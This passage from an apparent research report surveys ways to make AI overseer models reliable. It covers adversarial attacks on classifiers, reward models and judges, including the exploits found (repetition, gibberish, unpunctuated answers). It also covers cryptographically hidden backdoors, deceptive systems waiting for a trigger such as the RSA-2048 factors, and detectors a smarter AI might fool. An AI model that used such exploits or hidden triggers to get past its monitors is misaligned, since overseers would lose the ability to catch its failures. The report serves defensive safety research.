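Christiano thought each route would be more feasible if the overseer were much smarter than the system in training, and he hoped to achieve this by having AI systems assist the human. Such an overseer could recognise catastrophic answers that the adversary found, and the same assistance could strengthen the adversary. Developers could use verification to prove that a fast model of the overseer matches a slow, trusted one. A smarter overseer would also help with transparency, because understanding a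 network's reasoning probably takes something much smarter than the network.

One critic accepted that these methods would remove some failures but doubted that they could support a guarantee. An adversary would have to find every way of failing, since a single missed one could cause a catastrophe. Even if the adversary succeeded, developers would struggle to know that it had. Verification needs a specification, and most techniques require fast, unlimited access to it, whereas people are slow and expensive to consult. Christiano answered that the specification could be a model that takes only somewhat more compute than the one under test. The critic still expected a worst-case proof to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does. Nor could anybody be sure that transparency tools would reveal every failure in a form that people understand.

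Christiano also warned that using transparency to guide training could leave only the failures that developers can't see. UK AISI lists this selection effect as an open problem. Christiano thought that a developer with any doubts about the method should treat a visible potential catastrophe as a near miss and rework the project.

### The injury classifier

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested adversarial training in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, describes the task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors decided what counted as an injury, so the classifier was an overseer model. It failed if it let through a sentence that the contractors would say described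 an injury.

The team trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, then added examples from three kinds of attack. Contractors wrote about 1,500 by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased such examples to make about 12,500 more. Contractors then produced about 4,900 using a software tool, which highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested plausible replacements, ranked by how far each lowered the score. An attack succeeded if the score fell below 5% while the text was still injurious.

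For the final tests, the classifier blocked any snippet that scored above about 0.2%. This rejected roughly a quarter of harmless snippets but barely reduced the stories' quality. People preferred the filtered stories to unfiltered ones just over 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

| Measure | Baseline classifier | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
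| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The ordinary test was too small to show whether training had helped. Two misses in 2,447 injurious snippets are compatible with a miss rate as high as 1 in 390, and the team had already labelled 100,033 snippets to find that many injurious ones. The team estimated that finding one of the baseline's failures would cost about $10,000 in labels by random sampling, compared with about $8 if a contractor searched with the tool.

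Adversarial training doubled the cost of an attack, but only to about $16. The final classifier resisted most attacks aimed at earlier versions, while attacks that fooled it worked almost as well on those versions. Its remaining failures were therefore probably left over from earlier versions rather than caused by the training.

Four months after announcing the results, Redwood Research judged that its original account had been too positive. It had hoped for a classifier with no detectable failures, but failures still turned up in random samples. A colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to let it through.

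In its reassessment, Redwood Research also cautioned that the doubled times may show only that the classifier learned to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more reliable elsewhere. Contractors often reused the same tricks, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. Most of the contractors' examples were also borderline, because the instructions rewarded low scores, not severe injuries. The classifier had only 304 million parameters and didn't learn the attacks it trained on very well. Redwood concluded that a project that makes many mistakes will not easily achieve robustness, but that the experiment provides little evidence about what a better project could achieve.

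It also recommended tasks in which only a capable system can cause a catastrophe, such as hacking a data centre, because a system that capable should be able to refrain easily. Such tasks suit research on malign failures, but they are less useful for an overseer model, which can approve a disastrous command simply because it misunderstands the command.

### Attacks on reward models and judges

More recent work replaces the contractors with automated adversaries, which need some way to tell when they have succeeded without asking a person. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model for this. Let R₁(x) be the score from the model under attack and R₂(x) the score from the other. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that maximise

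R₁(x) − λR₂(x),

provided that R₁(x) stays above the average score for ordinary answers. With λ above 1, the attacker gains more by finding answers that the second model considers terrible than by raising the first model's score further.

Researchers attacked three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed that the higher-scoring answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they checked for the three models. Each model had its own weakness. One rewarded answers that merely repeated the prompt, another tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to answers without punctuation.

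Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 of these answers to its training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a standard one. The process took three times the computing power of standard training. Adding more attack examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

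The method takes little human labor because no person checked the new training labels. But the attacker can find only errors on which the two reward models differ, so it misses any command that both wrongly approve. The attack's eventual failure also gives no bound like 3/n on the error rate, because the attacker doesn't draw cases at random.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) avoid using a second reward model. They train one language model to write good answers and another to write bad ones, then steer each, word by word, towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly. A good answer with a low score or a bad answer with a high score becomes a new training example. Retraining on these examples made the reward model more robust on average to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings. The method relies on the steered models still writing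 good or bad answers as intended, which the researchers checked with AI judges.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to corrupt correct steps in mathematical solutions while a reward model learned to spot the errors. An algorithm compared each altered step with a reference solution to decide whether it was wrong. Using the reward model to guide problem-solving raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier reward model, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

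Juneja and colleagues also prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. But at equilibrium, the reward model could still make errors it cannot correct, and the researchers don't claim that training reaches an equilibrium.

A successful defence against one attack may do little against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this on a 3-billion-parameter reward model. They took 100 prompts on which it ranked the correct answer first, then edited each of the three wrong answers to try to make one score higher than the correct one. Each attack could make up to 512 rounds of edits and try 256 candidates a round. Training combined four methods and included examples of the first two attacks in the table. The averages count a failed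 attack as 512 rounds.

| Type of edit | Success before training | Success after | Average rounds before | Average rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

The attack in the last row is the most worrying, because it doesn't need access to the reward model's weights and the training didn't include it. Wu and colleagues' repair for *reWordBench*, training the model to give paraphrases similar scores, barely helped against any of the three attacks. By contrast, training on answers with irrelevant sentences inserted cut the success rate of inserting such sentences from 2.33% to 0.03%.

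These percentages depend on how hard the attacker tries. Tamber and colleagues show that the same models look much safer under smaller attack budgets. A developer who reports a low attack success rate therefore has to state the budget, and a later adversary may have a larger one.

Partial robustness can still be useful during training. Tamber and colleagues trained language models against the original and the hardened reward models. An AI judge preferred the results from the hardened one in 46.3% of comparisons and those from the original in 42.6%, and the rest were ties. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports that similar hardening cut one judge's rate of wrongful acceptances under attack from 32.3% to 10.0%. Both results suggest that an optimiser will take longer to find an exploit, but a 10% error rate under attack is far from a worst-case guarantee.

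### Describing a failure instead of producing it

Some failures occur only on inputs that an adversary can't produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives the example of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factorised. A deceptive AI system could behave well until the factors appeared in its input. An adversary couldn't trigger the failure without finding them, but somebody might publish them once the system was in use. The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to bring about.

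Christiano's proposed solution was to relax the adversary's task. It would describe a class of inputs, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", without having to produce one. If α is the description and x an input from deployment, the post measures the danger as

P(x fits α) × P(the system fails on x, given that x fits α).

The adversary looks for the description with the highest probability of an input fitting it multiplied by the probability of the system failing on such an input, and training penalises the system accordingly. If 1 input in a million would contain the factors and the system would fail on half of those, the probability of such a failure is 1 in 2 million, even though nobody can test a single case.

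Multiplying by the first probability also prevents the adversary from always winning by submitting the description "inputs on which the system fails". That description then scores exactly the system's true failure rate, so a safe system receives almost no penalty. The hard part becomes estimating the two probabilities.

Estimating the second probability requires interpretability. Since nobody can run the system on the inputs described, the checker has to work out from the network's internals that the network tests for the condition and what it would do if the condition held. The tools must also work on a network that has learned to disguise its reasoning. Christiano saw one reason for hope, which is that a network becomes capable only in the parts used during training. A competent malign failure should therefore rely on machinery that is active on ordinary training data, where people can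 study it. He thought this would help far less with benign failures, which need no such machinery.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lists further requirements. Whenever the system is too dangerous, there must be a description that would convince the checker of this, and the adversary must be able to find it without too much work. Training must also be able to produce a system that satisfies the checker. The post proposes building the checker from the system itself, with human help, which is circular if the system is already deceptive. One suggestion is to use an older version that people still trust.

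Weaker forms of relaxation already exist. One of the methods that Tamber and colleagues combined alters the numbers that represent each word inside the network, which need not match any real word after the change. This makes the adversary's search easier, but the method on its own lowered the success of the three attacks by only one to four percentage points. Christiano had warned that an adversary with too much control over a network's internals can make any network fail, even a safe one.

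Interpretability has made more progress with failures that developers already have examples of. *HARVE* (2026) compares a reward model's internal activity on good answers and on answers that exploit it, identifies the directions in which the activity differs, and makes the final score insensitive to them. Across eight reward models and 1,203 pairs of answers, this worked better than further training. Relaxed adversarial training, however, requires finding a failure inside the network before anyone has an example of it.

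### What verification can prove

A verifier tries to prove that a network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to do this for experimental networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. One property limited the score for a particular recommendation whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons, each of which either passes on its input or outputs zero. This allows up to 2^300 on-off patterns, but Reluplex proved properties without checking them all. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

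Later tools handle larger networks by calculating bounds instead of exact outputs. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each output x, and the network subtracts one from the other. The network's output is always 0. A simple verifier tracks only the range of each neuron's output, which is 0 to 1, so it calculates that the difference lies between −1 and 1.

Christiano described this as giving the adversary extra powers. The adversary may set the two neurons independently, which no real input could do. If it still can't cause a failure, no real input can either, and the proof is much shorter than a list of every input. If it can, the result is inconclusive, because the failure may be impossible in practice. Developers can train networks to keep such bounds tight, and tools of this kind now verify some image classifiers with millions of parameters.

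Statistical certificates reach further. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2019) classified many randomly altered copies of each image and took the most common answer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they certified with high confidence that 49% of test images would keep their correct label under any change below a fixed size. That size was small, equivalent to changing one colour value in one pixel by half its range.

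Language models are much harder to verify exactly. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They found that they could write shorter proofs when they better understood how the network worked. An overseer model has billions of parameters and a much more complex task.

Another obstacle besides size is that most of these proofs show that a verdict stays the same when the input changes slightly, not that the verdict is right. If an overseer model wrongly approves a command that deletes the backups, a robustness certificate proves that it approves every similar command too. Some small changes should also change the verdict, as when a command deletes the production database instead of the test database.

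To prove that S agrees with the overseer, a verifier would need a mathematical definition of H(x) for every case, including those no person has considered. Developers have only a finite list of past verdicts. Christiano suggested using a trusted model of the overseer, too slow for everyday use, as the definition. A successful proof would show that S makes exactly the same mistakes as the slow model. This would help because developers could concentrate their checks on the slow model, but it would not measure how far that model differs from the person.

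A verifier can work with properties that developers can write down without consulting a person, such as that swapping the order of two answers never changes which one wins. Developers can often enforce such properties more easily outside the network, by judging both orders and escalating if the verdicts differ, or by blocking every command that touches the backup directory. Verification would add most where a rule is easy to state but hard to enforce from outside, and few of the judgements that people delegate to an overseer model meet both conditions.

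### Failures that a designer can hide

Cryptography shows that no general method can find every failure. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues describe how a dishonest developer could alter a classifier so that it misbehaves only on inputs carrying a secret signal. Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. An overseer model altered this way would approve any command with a valid signature and otherwise behave exactly as before.

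Finding any input on which the two versions differ would require forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible amount of testing can find one, whether the tester draws inputs at random or uses an adversary that learns from the model's answers. Someone who could read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction that hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and training data. It works for certain simple networks whose first layer is random and relies on another cryptographic assumption.

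A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under some conditions, averaging a classifier's answers over randomly altered copies of an input neutralises backdoors triggered by small changes to that input.

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can detect a backdoor as it is being used. An attacker starts with a function f, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and produces an altered function f* that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs from f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender sees f* and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

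If functions of this type are easy to learn, the defender can draw fresh inputs, label them with f*, the model under suspicion, and train a new model on the results. Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000 and the defender uses 1,000 inputs. There is a 99% chance that all the labels match f's, in which case the training is the same as if f had supplied them. If the new model then predicts f correctly on 99% of inputs, it will usually give f's answer on the trigger, and its disagreement with f* exposes the backdoor. The defender would also get false alarms on about 1% of ordinary inputs, which a person could check. The method needs no human labelling because f* supplies all the labels.

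A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed roughly when ε is small compared with one over the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a class of functions is. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size, under cryptographic assumptions that let someone scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it doesn't help. Large neural networks can represent such programs. Decision trees are an encouraging exception, because the defender can read the tree and see that the trigger leads to a branch that ordinary inputs almost never reach. Defending decision trees appears to be easier than learning them.

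These impossibility results rule out a method that efficiently finds every failure in every network, so any guarantee from searching has to rely on something about how the network was made, such as the data and the training process. They don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable failures, because each result depends on a designer who deliberately builds in a secret. A mistake caused by too few labels isn't protected by a secret key, and a simple search could find the failures in the reward models that gave high scores to unpunctuated answers. But a hidden failure doesn't always require a dishonest developer, since a deceptive system could adopt a condition like the factors of RSA-2048 by itself.

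The positive results are also hard to apply to failures that nobody planted. The relearning defence works because the trigger is random and f is right about it. An overseer model's natural errors instead tend to fall where labels are scarce or people are hard to predict, and a new model trained on S's verdicts will often repeat them. Relearning, like comparing several networks, could catch a mistake peculiar to one network but would miss one that they all share.

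## Can the probability of a failure nobody has seen be estimated?

Researchers can estimate the probability of a failure that no test has produced, either by extrapolating from near misses or by using the network's internal activity. Some estimates reach probabilities hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a random test of the same size could measure. Each estimate depends on an assumption about cases outside the sample, so it isn't a bound like 3/n.

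### Extending a line beyond the sample

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. A test that samples one answer per prompt records only a pass or a failure, whereas p also shows how likely a prompt that passed is to fail on another attempt.

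The highest p in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, and extreme-value theory describes how such maximums behave. Its central theorem says that if the rescaled maximum approaches a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Roughly, one family covers heavy-tailed quantities, another covers many quantities with a ceiling, and the Gumbel family covers most of those in between. The upper tail of a Gumbel distribution shrinks exponentially, so if we plot the logarithm of the probability of exceeding a score against the score, the far end of the plot is close to a straight line, which is easy to extend.

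Since p can't exceed 1, Jones and colleagues first convert it to a score with no upper limit:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

They expect these scores to have a Gumbel tail by analogy with language-model scaling laws, in which the logarithm of the training loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Picking the worst of n prompts is, like training, a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy makes the method worth trying but doesn't prove that it works.

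The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw m prompts at random and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p to ψ and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Estimate how rare each score is. The highest of 1,000 is roughly a 1-in-1,000 score, and the tenth highest is roughly a 1-in-100 score.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(rarity) = aψ + b, to the ten points.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, set the rarity to 1/n, solve for ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the result back to a probability.

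In an example with invented scores, a developer has 1,000 commands that people have already judged dangerous and calculates the probability that an overseer model approves each one. The ten highest scores lie exactly on a line with a = −5.68 and b = −15.58.

| Rarity of the command | ψ | Probability that the model approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (observed) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (observed) | −1.53 | 1% |
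| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | 12.9% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | −0.31 | 25.5% |

The model is unlikely to approve any single command in the sample, but the developer can expect a deployment with 100,000 dangerous commands to include one command that the model would approve about one time in eight. The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the line. If the line had passed through 2% instead of 1% at the 1-in-1,000 point, with the 1-in-100 point unchanged, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would have been 29%, and if it had passed through 0.5%, the forecast would have been 4%.

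Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts designed to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, they generated 100,000 prompts and measured the probability of one specific harmful output. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. The table compares the errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

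| Quantity forecast | Average error, top-ten line | Average error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row uses the probability of a key word in the harmful output, which is higher than the probability of the whole output. An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have had very large errors. The line underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

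In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, under 100,000 different system prompts. The top-ten line predicted the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the normal distribution. Forecasts matter most for questions where no system prompt in the sample made the bad choice more likely than not. On those questions, the errors were 14 points for the top-ten line and 18 for the normal distribution.

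The deployments in these tests were up to about a thousand times the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but checking this would take millions or billions of prompts.

### Why a forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast's error into parts:

forecast − highest deployment score = T + C − G + a remainder.

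T is noise from drawing a limited sample. It has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and with ten points it tends to make the forecast too high.

C comes from curvature in the tail. Suppose scores follow a standard normal distribution and we draw a line through the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 points. Extending the line gives a 1-in-100,000 score of 4.6, but the true value is 4.3. If scores instead exceed t with probability 1/t³, the same method gives 21, but the true value is 46. The theorem about maximums doesn't remove this problem even for the normal distribution, whose maximums converge to a Gumbel distribution, because a real sample may be far too small for the limit to apply.

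G is the error from a rare kind of input missing from the sample, and it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose that in the invented example, 1 dangerous command in 20,000 uses an unusual encoding, and the overseer model approves such commands 90% of the time. A sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment with 100,000 dangerous commands will contain about five encoded ones. The forecast for the worst command would still be 12.9%, and the ten points could fit the line perfectly. Drawing the line differently would not help, because the ordinary commands carry no information about the encoded ones.

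This matters for natural prompts too. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to measure the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of this probability was too low for all eleven models they tested.

All of this assumes that the sample and the deployment come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be very close in KL divergence and still have arbitrarily different extreme scores once the deployment is large enough. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't ensure that this forecast still holds in deployment, just as it doesn't ensure that a bound on the tail probability does.

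### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that the line fits its tail. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small sample and a large simulated deployment. They use the sample to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore lets an individual score influence training only when that would lower the score.

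The first test was a password game, where the system prompt contains a secret and users try to extract it. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, was trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The second test was a gridworld, a simple simulated maze in which an agent has to reach a goal and avoid traps. Layouts with many traps made up about 0.15% of the total and were usually missing from the sample.

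The table gives the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error. Calibration means correcting the forecasts with a formula fitted to earlier ones.

| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Training for predictability | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictability, plus calibration | about 75 | 52 |
| Training to reduce risk | below 6 | 15 |
| Training to reduce risk, plus calibration | below 6 | 26 |
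| Calibration alone | below 6 | 6 |

Because these errors are squared, a 60-fold reduction means the typical error shrank by a factor of nearly 8, compared with less than 2.5 for the alternatives. The advantage is less clear in the gridworld, where ordinary training to reduce risk did just as well until the researchers added calibration.

Training for predictability also made the model safer. In the password game, it cut the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as training to reduce risk did. This figure covers only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the two trained versions never leaked it.

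On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler form of training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

These results show that training can reduce G for a rare kind of input that developers already have examples of. The new passwords and layouts were of the same kinds as those in training, including the rare kinds. An attack unlike anything in the training set could still make the forecast far too low. Training also requires a large set of scored inputs, so the method saves effort only if developers later need many forecasts from small samples.

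### Using the network's internals

Extrapolation from scores treats the network as a black box. In low-probability estimation, researchers may also use its weights and internal activity. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often transformers with one, two and four layers would pick a particular token as the most likely to come next, given random inputs from a stated distribution. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

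"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model would produce a rare token. Importance sampling concentrates on inputs likely to produce the token. Activation extrapolation models the distribution of the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that activity would produce the token, so it doesn't need to find an input that does.

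The main extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into a part in the direction that most favours the target token and a part containing everything else. It then combines the first part of each activation with the second part of every other. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include some very rare events. The method is accurate only if the two parts are close to independent.

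Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Because their measure of error is infinite for such an estimate, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This adjustment helped every method, but a developer who needs an estimate wouldn't have the true probabilities to fit the formula to.

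Parulekar and Liu's own method works through a series of thresholds. It starts with a set of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest and alters the copies slightly. Repeating this moves the set towards the rare event. If one activation in ten passes each threshold, nine thresholds are enough to estimate a probability of 1 in a billion:

P(event) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2 | pass 1) × … × P(pass 9 | pass 8).

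The estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of the model of ordinary activations that guides the alterations. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer transformers and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether an overseer model is safe would probably rather overestimate the probability of failure than underestimate it, but QLD's estimates are not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

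A more basic weakness of importance sampling is that some rare inputs are impractical to find. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen number. But the outputs behave as if random, so we can estimate the probability of each as 2^(−256) without finding an example. We might need the same kind of reasoning for an overseer model with a hidden trigger, such as a backdoor that an adversarial search can't find.

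### Estimates without samples

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since tried to develop this reasoning into a general method. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out ARC's long-term plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This would extend adversarial training to failures that no adversary can produce.

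Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how understanding a network could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^(−18). Measuring this directly would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the three conditions separately takes only about 3 million.

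Multiplying the three probabilities gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. If they have a common cause and always occur together, the probability of all three is 1 in a million, a trillion times higher than the product. Redundant programs that fail together pose the same problem. ARC therefore wants an explanation of the network's structure that would include any such common cause. An algorithm would use this explanation to calculate the estimate, so the explanation could be as large as the network and impossible for a person to read.

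ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time. The argument is that if the average output differs from a simple estimate by more than chance, something in the network's structure must cause the difference, and an explanation could describe that structure. Trained networks have a great deal of structure, so ARC expects the algorithm to do much better than sampling on them. A stronger version of the conjecture adds that developers could build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

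So far, the published evidence comes from much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies its input by a set of weights and applies a simple function to each result. The weights were random and the inputs normally distributed. The method estimates the network's average output by calculating how each layer changes the mean and covariances of the activity, along with higher-order measures of how far it departs from a normal distribution. This avoids running inputs through the network.

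For a fixed number of layers and a high enough required accuracy, the method can provably reach that accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and average performance over random weights. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and a more common activation function, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing power, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

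This supports the idea that calculation can beat sampling for rare events, but random networks lack the structure that training creates. Trained networks remain an open problem. ARC reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained, but it expects this method to fail there because the higher-order measures it leaves out may be the largest.

Matching the accuracy of random sampling may also be too low a standard for rare events. As *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, a guess of zero is very accurate in absolute terms. For an event with a probability of 1 in a billion, the squared error of that guess is 10^(−18). The expected squared error from 100,000 random samples is 10^(−14), 10,000 times larger. An algorithm could therefore beat sampling by this measure and still be useless for deciding whether a catastrophe is possible.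 Parulekar and Liu's tests avoid this problem by measuring errors relative to the true probability.

### When the failure is a disagreement with a person

None of these experiments forecasts how often a judge model disagrees with people. Jones and colleagues used output probabilities and checks for key words, and Schwarzer and Niekum used output probabilities and the agent's results in the maze. Wu and Hilton come closest when they discuss an event defined by GPT-4's verdict on an output, but there GPT-4 replaces the human judge instead of being tested against one.

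A computer can detect all of these events automatically, but to detect a disagreement, the developer also needs the overseer's verdict on each case. With extrapolation, the developer could still try to forecast a 1-in-100,000 case from 1,000 labels, where a random test would take 300,000. The forecast might be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The forecast would depend heavily on which cases were sampled. Model A makes minor errors on 2% of cases, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. These would probably supply all ten of the highest scores, and the line would then forecast more minor errors, not the error that costs 100,000. The invented example avoided this problem by using only commands that people had already judged dangerous. Any approval of such a command is a serious disagreement, so the developer needs no further labels and only has to measure the probability of approval.

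Extrapolating to unseen failures only works if the overseer model's probability of approving a dangerous command varies informatively from one command to another. If the model refuses every dangerous command in the sample with near certainty, and approves one unseen command with equal certainty, its scores on the sample may not indicate the risk. Such confident errors are also a problem for escalation.

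Mistaken labels would cause more trouble here than in an ordinary test of accuracy. Suppose people label 10,000 ordinary commands and wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 as dangerous. The overseer model correctly approves these ten commands with 99% probability, so they look like its ten worst errors, and the line is fitted entirely to labelling mistakes. It would take an expert little time to check the ten highest-scoring cases and replace any mislabelled ones.

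A slower, more careful AI judge could supply the verdicts instead. Methods that use a network's internals would need such a judge anyway to define the event mathematically, as verification would. But the result would miss any error that both models make.

ARC's plan also has this gap. It relies on a catastrophe detector, which might be a group of language models that investigate each output. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a smarter system could fool the detector. ARC has ideas for dealing with this but treats it as a separate problem. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would leave out every catastrophe the detector misses.

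Developers could test extrapolation on existing human judgements. Redwood Research collected 2,447 human-labelled injurious snippets from ordinary stories for its injury classifier. A researcher could fit the line to the classifier's scores on 100 of them, forecast its worst score on the other 2,347, and repeat this with many random splits. The results would show how well the forecast works for a real overseer model across a 23-fold increase in sample size, though only for kinds of injury that appear in those stories.

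## What do debate and amplification need from their model of the human judge?

So far in this report, the overseer model has judged an AI system's actions or answers directly. Researchers designed debate and amplification for work that is too complex for a person to judge that way. The overseer model instead answers many small questions, and a procedure combines its answers into a verdict on the work. The harm from its errors then depends on both the procedure and the error rate.

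In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, and a human judge picks the winner. In recursive versions, the debaters split a claim into subclaims, dispute one of them and repeat until the remaining question is simple enough for the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One debater says a function returns the wrong value, the dispute narrows to a library call, and in the end the judge only has to check which version of the library is in use. Training takes far more debates than people could judge, so a simulated judge, S, gives the final verdict.

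In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, passing those to copies of an AI system and combining the replies. Developers train the system to give the combined answer directly, and the person then uses the improved system to answer harder questions. In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described in 2018, developers also train a model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies. Amplification therefore uses the simulated human at every level of splitting, whereas debate uses it at the end of an argument.

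### Two claims about the judge

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what would have to be true for debate to make a system safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human work, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The case rests on four claims:

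1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
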